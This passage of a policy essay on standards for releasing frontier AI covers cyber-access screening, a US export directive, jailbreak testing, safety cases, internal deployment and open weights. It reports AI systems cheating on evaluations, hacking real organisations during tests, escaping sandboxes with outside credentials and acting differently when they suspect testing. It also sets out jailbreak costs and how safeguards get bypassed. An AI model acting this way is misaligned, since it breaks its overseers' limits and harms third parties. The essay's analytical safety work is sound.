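Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. That is enough to support the claim of serious harm, at least for cybersecurity. AISI also regards its results as a minimum, since a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve them.

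### What defenders gain from going first

Project Glasswing provides the main evidence that early access helps defenders. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the widely used video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity.

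These are the company's own figures, and a count of flaws does not measure how many attacks the project prevented. Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. Anthropic acknowledges that the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them.

The head start is also short. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Suppose attackers get such a model after six months, and a software maintainer needs four months to find the worst flaws, repair them and distribute the fixes. A maintainer who gets access in the first month would finish in time, but one who waits three months for approval would finish a month too late. Defenders gain from going first, but a slow or very selective programme wastes much of that gain.

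In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 members. Giving access only to selected members can protect widely shared software, since everyone who uses FFmpeg, for example, benefits when its maintainers fix it. But it does little for a water company outside the group whose weaknesses are in its own old systems.

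### Whether screening can tell people apart

Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. Suppose also that a check on applicants stops 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly refuses 2% of the honest ones. These figures are invented, but a check this accurate would be rather good.

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
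| Refused | 95 | 19,998 | 20,093 |
| Admitted | 5 | 979,902 | 979,907 |

The check reduces the share of malicious people from 1 in 10,000 applicants to about 1 in 196,000 approved users. But five malicious people have still got in, and whether that is tolerable depends on what each could do. Five people who send convincing scam emails are a nuisance, but if each could shut down a hospital, the result may be a disaster. The company still needs to monitor the people it has approved.

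Only 95 of the 20,093 applicants the company refused, or 0.47%, are malicious. Honest applicants are so numerous that even a small error rate affects far more of them than there are attackers. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence against anybody, and a company that shared its list of refused applicants with employers or the police would mostly be making innocent people look suspicious.

Repeated applications weaken the check further. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants try again after seven days, which is fair to someone who forgot a document. If a malicious applicant had an independent 5% chance each time, the chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts would be:

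1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Real attempts are not independent, because a reviewer can check earlier applications and a bad forgery may fail every time. But a group with many stolen identities can make each attempt look new.

The terms that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for applicants give no error rates, so nobody outside the companies can say how close the invented figures are to reality. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse, but argues that they work in combination with its other safeguards.

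Even an accurate identity check cannot establish what someone will do. An employee with a clean record can turn dishonest, and a thief can take over an honest person's account. This is why the companies ask for security keys and controlled devices, which protect an account after approval. Screening can reduce the risk, but it cannot by itself justify giving approved users a model with no safeguards.

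### Whether attackers have a substitute

Attackers who fail the screening may be able to get around it. In November 2026 the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had increased significantly since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the attackers combined automated hacking software originally meant for security testing with cheap open models or model access bought from illegal resellers.

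Both routes avoid the developer's vetting. Even when access is resold, the person sending the requests is not the one who passed the checks, if anyone did. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) found that underground markets also sell custom models and AI hacking services.

The attacks in the NCSC's report were fairly simple. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains that the attackers looked for systems exposed to the internet and tried weak passwords, exploiting years of neglected maintenance rather than newly discovered flaws. Attackers can now find within minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years. Denying these attackers access to Mythos or Astra would not have stopped them, and their victims could have chosen better passwords without using Mythos.

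The substitutes are worse for more difficult attacks. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI and CAISI jointly tested a later open-weight model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models. AISI cautioned that its measurement did not predict whether open models would reproduce the larger jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

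In one evaluation, the open model Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, the abilities that Glasswing was meant to keep from attackers. Some commentators nonetheless conclude that restriction is already pointless. Lawfare, for example, argued that "the genie is out of the bottle", citing this evaluation.

Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Delaying attackers' access to that ability by months is worthwhile if defenders use the time to repair systems, and it may prevent some attacks. But it can't justify permanently restricting a particular level of ability, because attackers will eventually get it whatever the developer does.

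### The June 2026 order against foreign users

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and began moving Glasswing members to the less restricted Mythos 5. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an export-control directive to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the suspension applied even to Anthropic employees who were not US citizens.

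Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic considered the problem narrow, and described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

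Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, including Americans. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* reported that the company had no way to apply the rule selectively that evening. A press release, EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), attributed this to the difficulty of verifying users' nationalities in real time. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. The government lifted the order within three weeks, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to US organisations that the government had approved.

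The government had a reason to consider foreign users. RUSI cites a late 2025 case in which, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. A hostile state can pay or force hackers to work for it, and American police cannot easily arrest those hackers.

But nationality is a poor way to find such people. The order didn't apply to American criminals, who can use the same methods to get round safeguards, but it did apply to a Canadian engineer at Anthropic and a German who maintains software that American hospitals use. Suppose that 300,000 of the honest applicants in the screening example and 60 of the 100 malicious ones were foreign. A nationality ban would refuse 15 times as many honest people as the original check and admit 40 malicious users instead of 5.

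Citizenship is also hard to check. A company can estimate a user's location from their internet connection, but foreigners may live in the United States and Americans may live abroad. Anthropic now requests ID from individual applicants, but it accepts driving licences, which generally do not establish citizenship. To enforce a rule based on citizenship, a developer would have to collect citizenship documents from everyone who used the model, whatever they used it for.

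A standard could address the same worry more directly by asking whether an applicant works for a hostile government or an organisation under sanctions, and where the work takes place. Those questions also produce mistakes, and a spy will lie when answering them, but the questions at least concern the danger the government described. If the danger is a fault in the safeguards, the developer has to repair it, because other users could still exploit it after one group is restricted.

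### Who loses from tiered access

Some capable defenders cannot meet the conditions. Individuals, however skilled, cannot apply for either company's attack-testing tiers. A new testing firm must wait until it is a year old unless it has one of the stronger credentials Anthropic accepts. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. RUSI warns that cutting off foreign users encourages other countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, which would leave American developers with less control over how people use AI.

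Developers can reduce this exclusion without giving everyone the unrestricted model. Anthropic is building Mythos 5 into other firms' security products and letting enterprise customers use it to scan their own code, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. It has also set aside $35 million in credits for work such as patching open-source software. A small charity with no security staff probably benefits more from a finished product than from a model it does not know how to use. But an independent researcher who wants to investigate something the product was not designed for still has to apply.

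The criteria also leave room for arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's lists of acceptable evidence are fairly specific, but providing that evidence does not guarantee approval. OpenAI could use its reference to strengthening the wider ecosystem to favour almost anyone it already respects. The risk is greater when a government helps choose the users. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, gives the hypothetical example of an administration secretly approving the Republican National Committee for early access before an election but not its Democratic counterpart. Nobody has shown that this happened, but if the criteria are unpublished, the excluded party might never find out.

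Supervision conflicts with privacy. An applicant hands over identity documents, and the developer stores conversations that may describe security flaws in the applicant's own systems. Those records help the developer catch attackers, but anyone who stole them would learn where to attack. As a compromise, Anthropic proposed running automated monitoring on records that stay in the customer's own storage. It had not yet made this generally available, and in the meantime it was letting some organisations with existing exemptions avoid retention. This kind of monitoring would be harder to offer to individuals, because few of them run their own secure storage.

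Selective access also gives developers power over competition. Axios described organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and called Anthropic and OpenAI the industry's "kingmakers". Glasswing's launch partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose smaller rivals had to wait. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security products, so each is deciding which of its competitors may use its best model. Because of this conflict of interest, the staff who decide on applications should not answer to the staff who sell the products, though the conflict does not prove that either company has favoured anyone.

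### What a fair access standard would need

A fair standard would first require any developer that offers a hosted model in tiers to publish its criteria for access. Each criterion should relate either to the danger or to the applicant's ability to use the model safely. Control over the devices that testers use is a relevant criterion, while citizenship mostly is not. The developer should also say what evidence it accepts and how long a decision should take. Anthropic already does much of this for its lower tiers, which shows that it is practical.

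Published criteria help attackers as well as honest applicants, because a criminal who knows that a firm must be a year old can register one and wait. This is a reason to keep some fraud checks secret, but not the basic conditions, which honest applicants need to know and a patient attacker would discover anyway.

The standard would also require developers to measure how often they wrongly accept or refuse applicants. An outside tester could submit invented applications, some honest and some malicious, and count the wrong decisions. The published result would be two figures, one for each kind of application, like the 95% and 2% in the example. With only one figure, a company could claim excellent security by refusing nearly everyone, or excellent openness by admitting nearly everyone.

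Developers should give refused applicants a reason specific enough to act on, such as "we could not confirm your employer", but they need not reveal how they detect forged passports. People who lose existing access need a reason even more, because they may have built their work around the model. A developer that suspects an attack in progress should be able to suspend the account first and explain within a few days.

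An appeal would correct many wrongful refusals but could also let in more malicious applicants. Suppose all 20,093 refused applicants appeal, and the second reviewer clears 90% of the honest ones and 5% of the malicious ones. About 18,000 honest people get access, leaving about 2,000 wrongly refused. About five more malicious people also get in, doubling their number to ten. That risk may be acceptable for a tier that allows malware analysis but not for one that allows attacks on power grids, so appeals for the higher tier could require stronger evidence.

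Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal. Neither company's published terms offer an appeal to anyone outside the company, and applying again to the same reviewers is a weak substitute. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be the best organization to run large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals if the companies seeking access did not control it.

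Restrictions should expire unless the developer renews them with fresh evidence. Since open models have recently trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity, a review every six months would be reasonable. The developer would have to show that attackers still lacked a comparable model, or that its hosted version was so much cheaper and easier to use that restricting it still prevented attacks. If it could show neither, it would give ordinary users access to that level of ability, but would still monitor for misuse and restrict any newer, more dangerous abilities.

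## What must be shown before and after release

Screening users lets some attackers through, and it does nothing about people who misuse the version sold to everyone. A release standard therefore has to cover the model as well as its users. Before release, the developer should test what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, then argue from the results that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer should then release the model in stages, monitor how people use it, and be able to withdraw it.

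### Testing what the model can do

Evaluators often test a model with its safeguards off, as AISI did in Zero Energy. The results help the developer decide which capability thresholds the model has crossed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a technical document published with the models in September, concludes that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not yet replace the rare experts who could develop a new one.

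The most direct tests measure how much a model helps people. In an experiment from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), non-experts wrote laboratory plans for work with viruses. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those who used only the internet (the confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9). Because odds differ from probabilities, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, this ratio would mean a success rate of about 34% in the other group, not 47%.

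Even a good experiment does not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished their research task in 16 hours without the model, yet graders never gave a report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that the company had not made clear what higher number would have changed the decision. Without such a number, outsiders who can check the test still have no way to check the company's conclusion.

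Capability tests can underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. AISI raised one model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points just by giving it better tools and instructions, so a developer that puts little effort into these will underestimate its model. Cheating can inflate a score. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of AISI's test runs, for example by searching online for the answers. A release standard should require evaluators to use the best available tools and to check records of what the model did as well as its final score.

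### How safeguards work

Ziosi and colleagues group safeguards by whether they act on the training data, the model, the system around it or the wider world. In data filtering, a developer removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The developer can also train the finished model to refuse harmful requests.

Other safeguards operate outside the model. Classifiers are separate programs that read requests or answers and block those that look dangerous. The developer can also monitor use of the model for suspicious patterns and ban the accounts responsible. Some developers pay outsiders who report ways around the safeguards. Because classifiers and monitoring run on the developer's servers, the developer can improve them without retraining the model, but anyone who runs a copy of the weights elsewhere can leave them out.

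Developers combine safeguards because each one sometimes fails. Suppose the model answers 1 in 100 dangerous requests and a classifier misses 1 in 100. If they fail independently, 1 request in 10,000 gets past both. But if the classifier misses exactly the requests the model answers, 1 in 100 still gets through, the same as without the classifier.

Strict safeguards also block honest users. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes a reporter who asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got an answer from a weaker model.

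Anthropic later made the filters less intrusive. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocked requests doesn't confirm this, because the number would also fall if the filters missed more harmful requests. Checking the claim requires testing both versions on requests known to be harmful.

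### How well safeguards hold against experts

AISI's red team poses as attackers and tries to get past developers' safeguards. A method that succeeds is a jailbreak, and one that works across many kinds of harmful request is a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

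The attacks had become harder to carry out, however. AISI tested two leading systems released six months apart, looking for a universal jailbreak that would produce help with biological misuse. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes on the first system, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours on the second, using a new kind of attack. That is about 40 times as much effort, and AISI thinks a novice would need far longer.

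Two systems cannot establish a general trend, and biological misuse is among the best-defended areas. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that bypassing safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models are not reliably safer. AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). It attributes most of the variation to how much work developers put into their defences.

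Experts could still bypass the safeguards on frontier models in 2026. That spring, AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In February, AISI had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which suggests that the hours an expert now needs may not protect a model for long. AISI shares its findings with the companies so they can fix the faults.

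*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, compared four models under the same conditions. The researchers built an automated toolkit from known kinds of attack and ran several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and similar threats. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area, and estimated what an attacker with their toolkit would spend to find one. Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break in every area, or $24 for hacking alone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

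These prices assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier attempts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Comparing models is still useful because an attacker who fails with one can try another, so the public's protection depends largely on the weakest widely available model. FAR.AI therefore proposes that every frontier model should at least withstand attacks that other developers already block, a standard that a company could hardly call technically impossible.

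Anthropic's results for Fable 5 need to be read with similar care. Testers, including outsiders in a bounty programme, found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The June 2026 directive came three days after the launch, and Anthropic understood it to be a response to a narrower bypass. The two reports can both be true, because safeguards with no known universal weakness can still fail on particular requests.

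### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer wants to show that its safeguards fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and the tests were independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests would be 0.9999ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the developer needs enough clean tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

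0.9999ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

So the developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total rises to about 47,000. After *n* tests without a failure, the failure rate is probably below about 3 ÷ *n*. A company that has run 1,000 such tests can therefore claim only a rate below 0.3%, which is 30 times the target.

Real tests are rarely independent. If a developer produces 30,000 prompts by rewording 100 basic requests, it may learn little more than it would from 100 tests. Even if the model passes all 100, the developer can claim only that the failure rate is below 3%.

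An attacker who adapts causes a deeper problem, because they can find weaknesses that random testing misses. Suppose a safeguard has one blind spot, which a random request would hit once in a million times. A developer that ran 30,000 random tests would have a 97% chance of missing it. But an attacker learns from each refusal what to try next, and after they find the blind spot, nearly all their requests may succeed, even though the failure rate on random requests is still one in a million. If the attacker publishes the method, other people can use it without having to search for the blind spot themselves.

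Random tests are a good way to measure how often safeguards fail by accident or block honest users. To show that safeguards resist attack, a developer should also report how many people tried to break them, how skilled they were, what access they had, how long they worked and whether they could learn from each attempt. A release standard should require both kinds of evidence, because "no failures in 30,000 prompts" and "no universal jailbreak in 1,000 expert hours" measure different things.

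### Grading a flaw

How a developer must respond to a jailbreak should depend on how serious it is. A standard that required withdrawing a model after any jailbreak would keep every model AISI has tested off the market. Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, but outsiders can use this statement only if they know what makes a jailbreak critical.

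The grade should depend mainly on what the flaw lets someone do that they could not do otherwise. A jailbreak that works on everything may matter little if the model knows nothing dangerous, while a narrow one could be very serious in a model that can break into company networks. The grade should also take into account how many requests the jailbreak works on, how much skill and money it takes to use, and whether instructions are already circulating. A workable scale might look like this:

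| Grade | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | One request gets through, and the answer adds nothing to a textbook | Repair in the next update |
| Moderate | An expert can repeatedly get limited help with something dangerous | Repair within days and look for past use |
| High | An expert can get nearly everything the model knows in a dangerous area | Restrict that ability until repaired |
| Critical | A novice can do the same cheaply, and the ability could cause mass harm | Withdraw the ability or the model immediately |

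The dispute in June shows why developers and governments should agree beforehand on a scale for grading flaws. Anthropic considered the flaw narrow, while the government considered it serious enough to cut off every foreign user. With an agreed scale, they could at least have argued about which grade the evidence supported. The developer should not have the final say on the grade, because a low one saves it money.

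A repair also needs testing. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked the technique behind the directive in over 99% of cases. If each attempt still had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If Anthropic banned the account after ten attempts, the chance would be about 10%. Whether the classifier is adequate can therefore depend on whether the product bans persistent attackers.

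### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a developer's explanation of why its evidence shows that a release is safe. A developer may have hundreds of test results and still lack this explanation. To write one, the developer starts with the conclusion it wants to support, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. It also states its assumptions, so that readers can see what would make the conclusion false.

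Suppose a developer claims that a hosted model will seriously help no more than five cybercriminals a year. It estimates from police and company records that 1,000 will try to use the model. Tests suggest that 2% of them can get past the filters, and past investigations suggest that monitoring catches 80% of those before they get enough help:

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 4

The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows how much the argument depends on few people getting past the filters. If someone publishes an easy jailbreak and the share who get past them rises from 2% to 50%, the estimate rises from four to 100. The developer therefore also needs evidence that it would notice a published jailbreak quickly and could fix it. Even a sound estimate of four does not show that four is acceptable. Someone must first set the limit of five, preferably someone other than the developer.

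Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, makes an argument of this kind about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One of its eight main claims is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have overlooked severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. The company bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it designed training to go wrong, a review of how it actually trained the models, and direct tests. It considers its other controls only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it has overlooked such misalignment, so the conclusion depends heavily on its ability to detect the problem. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models having stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes.

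Some critics doubt that anyone can yet make a sound safety case for frontier AI. Common Dreams quotes an essay in which Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warn that case-by-case approval could become "safety-washing", in which companies continue dangerous work with official approval. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds risk reports informative but worries that any developer could game them. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would not require judging each model's dangers.

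The objection is strongest for loss of control, because the evidence comes from today's models, while the worst dangers may come from later ones that behave differently. It is weaker for misuse of a hosted model, because testers can measure how long a jailbreak takes and the developer can see how people use the product. A cap on research computing might slow the arrival of more dangerous models, but a developer would still have to decide whether to release the model it already had.

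### Releasing in stages and being able to stop

A developer that releases a hosted model in stages can learn from each one, but a first stage without serious harm proves little by itself. If none of 1,000 early users causes serious harm, the approximation from the trial example suggests that fewer than 3 in 1,000 users like them would. A rate just below that would still mean nearly 3,000 harmful users among a million. The developer has also often vetted early users, so they are probably safer than the public. Each stage should therefore include new attempts to break the safeguards, and the developer should decide beforehand what result would stop the expansion.

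Developers sometimes halt a release over safety concerns. OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its researchers raised such concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a broader pause in an essay published on 30 November. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had found that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard it thought more capable models required. It had released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and called that model's safeguards robust.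 The two positions are compatible, because classifiers good enough for one model may be too weak for a more dangerous one.

This pause is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The release pause is good evidence that a developer can hold back a product before a disaster forces it to. But Amodei gave no figure that the classifiers must reach when he announced the pause, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company will resume too soon. Anthropic's competitors also have no obligation to wait.

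Withdrawing a model after release is harder, because customers may depend on it. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, customers could at least switch to its older models. A standard should require developers to keep such a replacement available. It should also require them to decide in advance who can order a withdrawal and which grade of flaw would trigger it, because a developer making these decisions during an emergency will be under great pressure to keep the product running.

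### Internal deployment

A model can do harm before any customer uses it. KTVU lists several cases that came to light in 2026. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its hacking ability. A Meta model reached the internet through a configuration error in a test and hacked another company. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. OpenAI's models intruded on the AI company Hugging Face. Government testers have had the same problem. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

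Everyday use inside the company creates further risks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that do privileged work, such as AI research, producing training data and maintaining the developer's own infrastructure. Customers cannot normally reach those systems. A misaligned or compromised model could put exploitable flaws into the company's code or corrupt the data used to train its successor. The company might then release the successor without knowing anything was wrong.

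California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei goes further and proposes that the law require a risk assessment every time a company starts to train a new frontier model or deploys one internally. Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally, and Amodei says the company recently limited staff use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

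An internal standard should apply before the first dangerous test. The developer should confirm that the test environment is closed, give the model only the permissions its task requires, and ensure that someone can stop it. It should also test the monitoring by trying to get forbidden actions past it. Charnock and colleagues report that a researcher from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's August report distinguishes monitoring that reviews actions afterwards from controls that block them. Both are useful, but reviewing actions afterwards cannot prevent a break-in that takes minutes.

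The models may also be getting better at respecting limits. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, or closed test environment, where the model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. Even the lowest rate means more than 50 scenarios. Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, apart from its twin Fable 5.2, so it may behave differently in real work.

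Amodei also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The wait would give testers time to find faults before the model affected its successor. Lifland's group estimates that a 60 to 90 day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and a 14-day rule by about two weeks, though both figures are very uncertain. The wait would also keep safety researchers from benefiting from the new model. A rule could let a small group study the model in a closed environment during that time, provided the model did not work on the company's training systems.

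### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the protections described so far. According to AISI, even basic techniques can cheaply undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Davies estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The developer has to prove that the model is safe before publishing the weights, because it cannot correct a mistake afterwards by monitoring use or withdrawing the model.

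Data filtering is the main hope for a safeguard that stays with the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested it by removing text on potentially dangerous biology from models' training data. The models kept their general abilities but did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) meant to restore that knowledge. Stephen Casper, a co-author, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the models had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities".

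Later research on specialised biological models, which learn from DNA and protein sequences, was less encouraging. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes experiments in which harmful knowledge persisted in a filtered model and researchers could recover it with common techniques. In October 2026 AISI found that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not stop them, because they can retrain the model on the missing data if it is public, and that AI agents can now help them do this.

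Filtering may work even less well for hacking, which depends heavily on ordinary programming skill that a developer cannot remove without ruining the product. Suppose a company's last model scored 30% on a hacking test and its new one would score 90%. If removing cyberattack material from the training data cuts the new score to 80%, filtering has prevented only a sixth of the increase. The company could truthfully report that filtering made the new model worse at hacking, but that model would still give an attacker far more help than the last one did.

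The case for publishing weights is nonetheless strong. When the June directive led Anthropic to disable two models, its customers could do nothing. A hospital or a foreign government running an open-weight model on its own computers would still have had it. Those users also know that nobody can secretly change the model. Anthropic planned for Fable 5 to give people who seemed to be developing rival models worse answers without telling them. It abandoned the secrecy after an outcry, but customers had learned of the plan only because the company disclosed it on page 13 of a technical document.

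Open weights also let researchers examine a model without asking permission from the company whose claims they are checking. They help defenders who do not qualify for restricted programmes. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that giving a capability to only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". If a few companies control the most useful technology, they can decide who may compete with them and on what terms. Open weights limit that power in a way that even a well-written access policy cannot, because the company can rewrite its policy.

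Supporters of openness can also argue that closed models are often less secure than their developers imply. An attacker who can break a hosted model's safeguards for $58 has little need to download an open-weight model. Banning an open-weight model because it is easy to misuse would be inconsistent with letting a company sell a more capable one whose safeguards barely work.

These arguments justify publishing most models. They are weaker for a model that could give many people the means to cause mass harm, because the benefits of publication can usually wait a few months and the harm may be irreversible. The standard should therefore depend on what the model can do in an attacker's hands. Before publishing the weights, the developer should have skilled testers remove the safeguards, retrain the model on relevant data and give it good tools. If the model still falls below the threshold for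 serious harm, or adds little to what people can already do with freely available models, the developer should be free to publish it.

Hosting the model before publishing its weights gives outsiders more time to find problems, but testing through a hosted service cannot show what someone could do by retraining the model. The developer should therefore also give independent testers the weights in confidence before release.

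If a model fails the test, the developer should delay publishing the weights but not rule out publishing them later. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when attackers can use it in practice. Because the cost of building a model with any given ability tends to fall quickly, the buffer will run out even if every current developer cooperates. The developer should therefore repeat the assessment at fixed intervals and publish the weights once better defences or the spread of comparable models has made the added risk small.

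## What an audit checks and how much access it needs

An audit is an outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. Developers produce most of the evidence about their own models, and much of it is confidential, so an auditor can confirm claims that the public cannot, such as a company's report that it held back a release until it had repaired a fault.

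ISO, the international standards body, describes an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging how far an organisation meets set criteria. IAM's *Endorsed Assessors Code of Practice* quotes this definition and treats certification as a separate step, so a company can be audited without being certified. In certification, an independent body gives written assurance that the organisation conforms to a standard.

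Suppose a developer claims that a classifier screens every request to its model and misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous ones. Sending the model dangerous requests and counting the misses is an evaluation. Comparing the classifier's logs with the total number of requests, to check whether it screened them all, is verification, which means confirming or refuting a specific claim. An auditor may do both, and then judges whether the company meets a standard, such as a rule that developers must screen all requests and repair failures within a week.

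*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms in much this way. AISI's attempts to jailbreak models are evaluations by this definition. They measure how well safeguards hold, but not whether the developer followed its own rules when it saw the results.

### Why the company is the thing to audit

An auditor can be right about a model and still mislead people about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error.

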